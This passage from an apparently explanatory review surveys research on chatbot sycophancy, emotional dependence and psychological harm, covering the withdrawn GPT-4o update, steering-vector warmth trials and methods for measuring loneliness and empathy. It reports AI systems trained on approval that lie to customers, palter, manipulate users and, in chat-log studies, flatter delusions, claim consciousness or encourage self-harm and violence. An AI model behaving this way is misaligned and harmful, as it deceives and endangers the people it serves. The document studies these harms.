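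The obvious remedies did not work well either. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

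The study's users were all simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies. The results therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many real people would give it. The models were also small and are now old. But the problem comes from the reward, and Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

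### Indifference to the truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated shop. An assistant built on a small Llama model had product information that the customer could not see. Sometimes this information showed that the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, and sometimes information about the feature was missing. Before training on customer satisfaction, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases in which it did not, and in 20.9% of cases in which the information was missing. After training, it did so in 67.9% and 84.5% of these cases. Satisfaction also rose sharply, presumably because customers gave their ratings before they could discover the truth.

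Training might have confused the model about the products, or it might have made the model stop reporting what it had read. To find out which, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each claim. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between those probabilities and what the model told customers. A model scores close to 0 if it is honest or if it consistently lies, because its claims then reliably match or contradict the probabilities. It scores close to 1 if its claims are unrelated to the probabilities, in line with Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

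Training raised the index by 0.285, so the model became more indifferent to the truth. This supports Véliz's claim that chatbots say what people prefer, at least for small models trained in this way. The probabilities are only a rough substitute for beliefs, and philosophers such as Connolly doubt that language models have any.

The trained model also misled customers with statements that were literally true. *Machine Bullshit* calls this "paltering." An example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning the risk. Fact-checking each sentence separately would miss it. Paltering became more common after training, and the harm it did to customers' decisions nearly doubled.

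### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

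OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. In an earlier statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

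This episode is the best evidence that training on approval can harm a real product, because it comes from the company itself and involves real users. It is less conclusive than an experiment, since OpenAI changed the chatbot's memory and other features at the same time and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also suggests that users' approval is a poor safety check. The users who tried the update saw nothing wrong with it, much as the participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment found the manipulative assistants helpful.

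### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and those that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. A goodbye that keeps someone talking for another 82 seconds would be very unlikely to qualify by itself, but a company that repeated it every night to a dependent user might be at greater risk of breaking the law.

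The US Federal Trade Commission relies mainly on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, develop characters and make money from users' engagement. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Through such demands, the agency can obtain evidence that outside researchers rarely see. For example, company records could show whether an app begs users to stay because an employee wrote the plea, because training rewarded it or because a user created a character that begs.

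## How long-term psychological effects are measured

An audit can show within days whether an app sends pleading messages when users say goodbye. It is much harder to find out whether a year of use makes people lonelier or less empathic, because nobody can observe how the same people would have fared without the app. Researchers have to estimate that outcome, and each method is open to a different error.

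### Surveys and panels

The quickest method is a cross-sectional survey, which asks users and non-users at one point in time how lonely they are. It misleads if loneliness draws people to chatbots. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 200 of them lonely, and a companion chatbot that has no effect on anyone. Half of the lonely adults try it, and so do 10% of the others. Of the 180 users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users. A survey would therefore find loneliness more than four times as common among users.

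Samples of real users can be lopsided. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, a much higher rate than among comparable students. Replika may have made them lonely, or lonely students may have sought it out. Self-selection can also hide harm. If a chatbot made people lonelier but sociable people used it most, its heaviest users might seem no lonelier than anyone else.

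A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can account for how lonely each person was at the start. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Their results depended on the measure they used. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

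Panels can't rule out the effects of events between surveys. Someone whose marriage ends in March may be both lonelier and talking to a chatbot more by June, and the divorce could explain both. Panels also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 answered again about a year later. Most of the others had left the website where they were recruited. The heaviest users and the people with the highest well-being were less likely to answer the second survey, and statistics can only partly correct for this. Only the second survey asked about time spent with other people, so the data can't show whether heavy chatbot use or a lack of company came first.

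### Trials and deactivation experiments

Random assignment solves self-selection, because lonely people and people on the verge of divorce end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to Replika every day for three weeks while others played word games. Kirk and colleagues had participants talk every weekday for four weeks to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold to very warm, while 1,506 people in a parallel trial had only one conversation. The moderately warm versions appealed to people most, which comparing only the coldest and warmest versions would not have shown.

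The weakness of such trials is that people use the chatbot because researchers ask them to. Someone paid to chat for ten minutes on weekdays may never feel the urge that keeps a lonely user chatting until four in the morning. It would also be unethical to make a 13-year-old confide in a chatbot for five years as an experiment.

Deactivation experiments start from existing users and pay some of them to stop, so they test established habits and current products. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services in participants' browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may have stayed away. Deactivation experiments can also miss harm that persists after people stop. If years of confiding in a chatbot had made someone less patient with friends, two weeks without it might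 not restore that patience.

### Conversation records and sudden changes

Records of real conversations show what people typed, which may differ from what they remember. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe an analysis of chats by people who had experienced delusional thinking while using chatbots. The users had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbots' replies, while the chatbots had a longer-lasting influence on the users. A questionnaire could not have traced this from message to message. But because the records came only from people who had experienced delusional thinking, they can't show how common it is among chatbot users. They also don't show what users do after closing the app. If the woman who shouted at her sister types that she is going to apologize, the record won't show whether she did.

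Companies sometimes create a natural experiment by changing a product overnight. Users reported reactions like grief when Replika removed a companionship feature and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, according to Maurich Novelli and colleagues. Users didn't choose these changes, so comparing the same people before and after avoids some of the self-selection in ordinary surveys. However, researchers can make this comparison only if they measured people beforehand. Otherwise they depend on those who speak up afterwards, who are probably the most upset. The reactions also show what it is like to lose a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot did the person good or harm, since people may grieve in either case.

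### Loneliness and empathy questionnaires

Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The standard version has 20 questions, such as how often a person feels left out or lacks companionship. It avoids the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves, and a total of 20 answers is more reliable than a single answer. But the scale predates companion chatbots. A man who talks to Replika every night may count it as companionship and answer that he never lacks any. His score would then improve even if he saw no more of other people.

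In the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a common empathy questionnaire, people rate how well 28 statements about habits and feelings describe them. One statement is about having trouble imagining how someone else sees a situation. According to *Shared Characteristics of Intrinsic Connectivity Networks Underlying Interoceptive Awareness and Empathy*, seven statements cover each of four traits: perspective-taking, empathic concern, fantasy (identifying with characters in books and films) and personal distress (anxiety at the sight of someone else's suffering).

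Some researchers add the four scores together, so a person who became more anxious around crying friends would score as more empathic. However, *Measures of empathy and compassion* (Vieten, Rubanovich and colleagues, 2024) describes personal distress as a barrier to compassion. The paper found 503 measures of empathy, compassion or both, so two studies of "empathy" may have measured different things. In research on AI, the word may refer to the chatbot rather than the user. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), for example, 109 office workers rated how empathic chatbots were in 695 conversations. Such ratings can't show whether the workers became more or less empathic.

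### What self-report misses

People who often misread others may not notice their mistakes, so they are poor judges of their own perspective-taking. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, combined earlier studies and found that self-ratings accounted for only about 1% of the differences in scores on cognitive empathy tests. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, questionnaire and test scores correlated at −0.06 for cognitive empathy and 0.31 for affective empathy. People seem to judge how strongly they respond to others' emotions better than how well they understand them. If chatbots did weaken perspective-taking, as Turkle predicts, a questionnaire could easily miss it.

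Empathy tests typically show people photographs or films and ask what someone is feeling, but psychologists still dispute whether a popular version, which shows only the eyes, measures social understanding at all. Researchers can also ask other people how empathetic someone is towards them. *Simulated-patient evaluations during formative interviews predict exam performance better than self-reported empathy* reports that ratings by people playing patients predicted medical students' later exam results better than the students' own ratings or their skill at recognising emotions. A study of chatbot users could likewise ask their partners and friends.

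Self-reflection is even harder to measure, because people who lack insight are unlikely to know it. On the Self-Reflection and Insight Scale, people rate how much they examine their thoughts and feelings and, separately, how well they understand them. The woman who quarrelled with her sister could score highly on both after a chatbot had agreed every night for a month that she had done nothing wrong. A better test might be to ask both sisters to describe the dinner and check whether the woman mentions that she was an hour late.

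Scales of problematic use draw on addiction research. Their questions cover failed attempts to cut down, distress when the product is unavailable, and neglect of sleep or work. The scores depend on people admitting to these problems, and a high score for distress alone may mean little, since many people would also be upset to lose their car.

People are not very accurate even about how much they use a technology. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it less than the comparison group did. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the two groups. Records are therefore a useful check on self-reports when people agree to share them.

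Daily surveys reduce memory errors because people can recall today more easily than the past fortnight. Zhao and colleagues sent 11 short daily surveys asking how many people participants had met and how long they had spent socialising. Results also depend on how soon after a chat people are asked. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, told 404 Media that people do feel better straight after talking to a chatbot, but that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard". A survey at the end of each chat may therefore find a benefit that doesn't last the week.

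### Statistical power

A trial with good measures can still have too few participants to detect an effect reliably. Its power is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. Suppose *n* people use a chatbot and another *n* don't. Chance alone makes the difference between the groups' averages vary from one trial to the next, with a standard error of about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is *d* standard deviations, then *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 15.7/*d*² people per group. Researchers usually round this to 16/*d*².

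A trial needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but nearly 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1. Measuring everyone beforehand reduces these numbers, because much of the spread in loneliness scores comes from lasting differences between people. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of *r*, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.1. Measuring people several times afterwards also helps, because it averages out good and bad days.

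Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, but the estimated effect on loneliness was 0.10. Simply comparing final scores between their groups of 306 and 319 people would detect an effect that small only about a quarter of the time. Their earlier and repeated surveys made the estimate more precise, but it is still compatible with effects from almost zero to nearly 0.2.

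Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In that same simple comparison, an estimate would have to be about 0.16 to count as significant. If the true effect was 0.10, every significant result would be more than 50% too large. A non-significant result also doesn't show that a chatbot is harmless. The three-week Replika trial found no overall effect on loneliness among 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. But a simple comparison of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.4 or larger.

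Trials are even less suited to finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, about 37% of trials with 1,000 users would include no such case.

### What the other group does

How useful a chatbot appears can depend on what it is compared with. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial, led by Li, with 296 new university students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Students who can text one another therefore miss out on that benefit if they choose the chatbot instead. The journal is the fairer comparison for someone with nobody to text, and the chatbot did no harm by that standard.

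| Comparison group | What the trial can show |
|---|---|
| No chatbot and no other task | Whether the whole routine has an effect, including regular time spent thinking about a problem |
| Journal or word games | Whether a chatbot does more than another daily activity |
| Neutral chatbot | Whether flattery adds something to the effect of talking to a chatbot |
| Challenging chatbot | Whether agreement and challenge differ, but not which of them caused the difference |
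| Another person | Whether a chatbot is as good as human company |

Ibrahim and colleagues used three of these comparisons in their three-week trial: a neutral chatbot, a challenging one and no chatbot. Language models affirm users so readily that the researchers needed a second step to remove validating phrases from the neutral chatbot's replies, so it was probably more neutral than the chatbots people ordinarily use. The group without a chatbot answered surveys only at the start and the end, while the other groups discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions.

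Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate an app's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a well-being app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester even among students without the app, probably because they were settling in, but it fell faster among those with it. If the trial had followed only app users, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the app.

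### Dropout, guesswork and many outcomes

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a study, but they can become less comparable as people drop out. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 85.9% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those who gave it up for one day. Bonuses may explain the gap, since the first group could earn $80 and the second only $5.71. If the people who left the second group were mostly busy and sociable, those who stayed would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and giving up AI for two weeks would look more beneficial than it was. If the loneliest left, it would look less beneficial than it was. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for known differences between people who stayed and people who left, but such adjustments can't account for unmeasured differences.

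Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. People paid to avoid ChatGPT for two weeks know that they are in the group giving it up. Partly for this reason, Zhao and colleagues asked the comparison group to give up AI for a day, so that everyone had given something up. Researchers can hide the purpose more easily when both groups use a chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of chatbot they had. People can also behave differently when they know they are being watched, so the researchers in the Replika trial waited until the end to ask for permission to collect the conversations.

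A trial that measures many outcomes will probably produce a false positive. With 20 unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Researchers guard against this by registering their main predictions in advance and setting a stricter standard for the rest. Zhao and colleagues registered predictions about loneliness and emotional state, and only loneliness changed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery lowers satisfaction with other people. This result met a stricter standard, but they had registered it as exploratory, so it needs replication more than a main prediction would.

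### Old models and short trials

Chatbots change faster than researchers can study them. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, also from 2024. Such results are a better guide to the effects of a behaviour, such as constant agreement, than to the effects of any current product, and they remain useful as long as newer chatbots behave the same way. In panel studies, the product can also change while the study is under way. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026 and could not find out when the company had changed its models or rules.

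Most trials last two to five weeks. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* followed students over a semester. The two panel studies lasted about a year, but researchers did not assign participants to use a chatbot. So far, the good evidence mostly covers a few weeks, and the evidence covering a year is weaker.

A study of a few weeks can't show whether an effect will grow, level off or reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that satisfaction dropped by 0.2 standard deviations over three weeks. At that rate, the drop would reach about 3.5 standard deviations in a year, which is hardly credible, so it must slow down at some point, but nobody knows when. Some effects may also appear late. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks didn't feel more competent and autonomous than the comparison group until the follow-up, two weeks after they were free to use it again.

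### The internet paradox

Psychologists have been misled by early results before. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, studied 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first one to two years online. Heavier internet users talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. The New York Times put the study on its front page with the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". But most of the effects were tiny, according to a book from ABC-CLIO. For example, participants' local social circles shrank from an average of 24 people to 23.

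The researchers surveyed the families again two to three years after they had first gone online. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported that the harms had largely faded. According to Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, heavier use was still associated with more stress, but it no longer predicted loneliness, and in the later period it was associated with a fall in depressive symptoms. In a second sample, followed from 1998 to 1999, the effects were mostly positive. Outgoing people benefited, but introverts tended to become lonelier the more they used the internet.

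Kiesler and colleagues could not tell whether the users or the internet had changed. People may have learned to use the internet better. They also had more friends to find there, because the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. The first explanation could apply to chatbots, since people may tire of flattery or learn to distrust it. The second applies much less well, because a conversation with a chatbot has only one person in it, however many other people use chatbots.

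The second study was supposed to be a randomised trial. Among households that had bought a computer, the researchers gave half free internet access and the rest cash. Within six months, 84% of the households given cash had gone online, so the researchers could no longer compare households with and without internet access. Zhao and colleagues expect people who don't use AI to become just as rare, which is one reason they paid people to stop using it.

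## Whether users become dependent, and who is seriously harmed

Dependence means continuing to feel driven to use something even though it brings less pleasure or benefit. Daily use of a chatbot doesn't by itself show dependence, because the person may simply enjoy it. To detect dependence, researchers have to measure both how much people enjoy a chatbot and how much they want to use it, repeatedly over time. Kirk and colleagues did this in their month-long trial, which provides the best experimental evidence on the question.

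### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

The researchers used a steering vector because they wanted to change only how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, *v*. Partway through the calculation, researchers multiply it by λ and add it to the model's own list, *h*, so that the model continues from *h* + λ*v*. The multiplier λ sets the strength. A positive value makes the model friendlier, a negative value makes it more formal, and zero leaves it unchanged.

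To find the vector *v*, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a reserved one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely. Each participant then talked to a Llama 3.1 model with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as this Llama model with λ at 0.28.

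Written instructions can also make a chatbot warm or cold, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

But the vector increased sycophancy along with warmth. The model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced. The trial therefore can't show whether its effects came from friendliness or flattery.

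### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave a cigarette and hardly enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking participants once a week how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The researchers call this sadness "separation distress".

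Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,820 stayed to the end. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated government policy. People in the parallel trial, who had a single conversation, answered questions again a month later. The table compares people in the month-long trial who used a warm version (λ above zero) with those who used a cold one (λ below zero). All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

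| Outcome | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10 points |
| Separation distress | +6 points |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +5 points |
| Emotional health (mood, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations |
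| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The warm versions lost their lead partly because people tired of them and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. Separation distress rose by about two points a week across all the groups, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. People also felt less understood over time. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on belief in AI consciousness or on plans to seek AI companionship, so these changes seem to happen only with repeated use.

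Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because too much warmth puts people off. Of the five settings, 0.5 was also among the closest to current chatbots.

Some of this may have a more innocent explanation. Novelty wears off in good marriages too, and most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People also feel sad when a holiday ends. Kirk and colleagues reply that a deepening human relationship brings benefits, whereas they detected none from a month with a warm chatbot. Their 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was narrow, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. But this estimate compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show how people would have fared without a chatbot.

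The researchers also tested behavior by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offering them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing. Still, 44% did, and the odds were twice as high as after a single conversation. On average, though, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to a warm version than to a cold one. The goodbye test was the only measure that did not rely on questionnaires, and it only partly supports the others.

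The topic mattered as well as the warmth. People who talked about their feelings relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, by 8.6 points, and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Talking about feelings may not have done harm, though, because people who discussed emotions were no worse off than those who had only one conversation, while those who discussed politics were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. However, people were not randomly assigned to the different trials, so the comparison with those who had one conversation is weaker than the others.

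### The 23% with a "dependency" profile

The researchers also fitted a straight line to each participant's ratings to see whether liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the paper describes as a sign of dependency forming.

This share includes everyone in the trial, even those with the coldest chatbot, so it isn't the share of people whom warm chatbots made dependent. Warmth raised the share by only about four points, from roughly 21% to 25%. That difference gives the paper's estimate of one extra case for every 23 people exposed (1 ÷ 0.043). For people who discussed emotions with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, the paper's estimate was one extra case for every 11.

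The profile also falls far short of addiction. It depends on whether each line rises or falls, not on how steeply, so a participant whose sadness rose from 40 to 42 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 would qualify. Wanting was measured with a single question that people answered four times, the last time just before the chatbot disappeared.

Coincidence could produce many cases of people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Over time, 68% of participants wanted it more and 41% liked it less. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. Only 23% did, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

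The difference between the warm and cold groups is better evidence, because participants were assigned to them at random. But Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase and so produce a *p*-value half as large as an ordinary two-sided test would. For warmth alone, *p* was 0.025, which doubles to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. For warmth combined with emotional topics, *p* was 0.002, which remains convincing when doubled. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that confiding in a warm chatbot makes this pattern more common, but it doesn't show that the pattern lasts or harms anyone.

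A more capable model than the one in the trial might also hold people's interest for longer, so that they would keep liking it as well as wanting it.

### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another month-long trial, this time with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The trial had no group without a chatbot.

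With time spent held equal, both voices produced slightly less emotional dependence than text. The adjustment for time makes this result a little less reliable than a purely randomised comparison. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average and people who typed did so for 4.4, so a comparison at six minutes a day is between typical talkers and unusually keen typists. This brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment had removed.

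In Fang and colleagues' study, assigned personal topics led to slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance, but only in comparison with political topics. Fang and colleagues' assigned topics, for example, asked people to reflect on what they were grateful for, while people who could choose might return to whatever was troubling them.

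*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable. Newspapers and later studies mostly cite this finding, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of time. Most participants did little more than the study required, and average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom only 39% finished.

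Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary use. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as pet names and expressions of affection or loneliness. They then focused on about 6,000 of the heaviest users of its voice mode. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rate held steady or fell for most people but rose for a small minority.

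This is the best available evidence of how unevenly emotional use is spread among users, and no outside researcher could have produced it. But it comes from the company that sells the product, and it can't show why the minority changed. The researchers say that events in people's lives could explain the change as well as anything the chatbot did.

Most people who regularly use companion apps don't use them constantly. In a survey of 404 regular users described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, 15% logged on every day and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

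### When a company changes a companion

Sudden changes to a product reveal attachments that might otherwise go unnoticed. In February 2023 Replika's chatbots began to refuse erotic role-play. One user said, "It's hurting like hell," which Vice used for the headline of a report that Kirk and colleagues cite. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

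*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose companion chatbots had changed or vanished. Users described low mood, isolation and distress at the separation, and often spoke of the chatbot as having died. Some then avoided chatbots altogether, while others exported their old conversations and wrote instructions to recreate the character on another service. The grief can be harder to bear because other people think it is ridiculous, which leaves the user to mourn alone.

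These reactions show that some people become strongly attached, but not how many. In Phang and colleagues' survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users, heavy users of the voice mode said they would be only slightly more upset than other users if its voice or personality changed.

Grief over losing a chatbot also doesn't show whether the attachment was healthy. This is especially hard to judge with GPT-4o, because OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of it for flattering users. Users who wanted GPT-4o back may have missed a good writing partner, a friend or a flatterer, and we can't tell which from their protests.

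### Addiction, attachment or neither

Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, and researchers disagree about whether it should be. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on an analysis of 334 posts and comments from online discussion boards by people who believed they were addicted. They described familiar symptoms of addiction: chatbots dominated their thoughts, interfered with their responsibilities and drew them back after they had tried to stop. Some were absorbed in role-play, some in a companion chatbot and some in asking one question after another. The researchers attribute the appeal to what they call the "AI genie", a program that gives users almost anything they want for almost no effort.

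*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* adds that chatbots share features with gambling and other potentially addictive activities. It lists constant availability, rapid personal feedback and little risk of rejection. These shared features show only that addiction is possible, and constant availability is also a feature of ordinary products such as weather apps. The evidence from discussion boards is more direct, although it comes from people who had already decided they had a problem.

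Several reviews are more cautious. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes some studies in which people felt anxious or "incomplete" without AI, and others that treat excessive attachment as the main problem. These may be different conditions, since a programmer who panics when ChatGPT is down before a deadline may feel no attachment to it. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues take the grief of companion users seriously, but say the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on an AI companion as a clinical disorder.

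One way to separate addiction from attachment is to ask whether a substitute would do. A gambler whose betting shop closes will go to another, whereas a widow misses a particular person. Users who spend weeks rebuilding a lost chatbot companion behave more like the widow, although the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* presents this only as a hypothesis. It proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for cases in which someone repeatedly fails to adapt to losing a particular chatbot, but leaves open whether the concept predicts lasting distress better than existing measures do.

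Attachment may also be the wrong word. Attachment theory explains why a frightened child runs to a parent and explores more boldly when the parent is near. A chatbot may offer comfort in the same way, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* uses the theory to explain people's bonds with companions. But agreeing with a statement about feeling sad on a Friday is a very weak test of attachment. Researchers would have to find that users seek the chatbot when they are afraid and cope better with the world because it is there to show attachment in the full sense. They would have to find people who keep failing to stop even though their work, sleep or relationships suffer to show addiction. Trials of paid volunteers who chat for ten minutes a day can't establish attachment in this sense or addiction.

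### What averages can hide

Serious harm to a few people barely changes a trial's average. If one user in 1,000 had their emotional health fall by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations. The margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial was about 25 times as large.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

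The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label them. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they described the user or the user's ideas as having great significance, for example by saying that an insight could be worth billions. In 21.2%, they presented themselves as conscious or as having feelings. Users typically came to believe that they had made a scientific breakthrough, awakened a conscious being, or both.

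After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became far more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and to claim or imply that it was conscious. Conversations also went on for about twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The researchers say these results are correlations, so the romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more romantic and more talkative.

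In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. When users expressed thoughts of violence towards others, in 82 messages, the chatbots discouraged it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged the violence, 17% in one passage and 33.3% in others. In one such exchange, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill its staff. The chatbot urged him to try to bring her back first, and endorsed retribution if that failed.

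About four-fifths of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. Newer models may respond better, but the researchers also found flattery and delusional content in the smaller number of conversations with GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4o.

### Did the chatbot cause the delusion?

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way that chatbots could strengthen a user's suspicions. The user voices a suspicion and the chatbot, trained to please, takes it seriously. The user grows more certain and writes a more suspicious message. The next reply is then more suspicious too, because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

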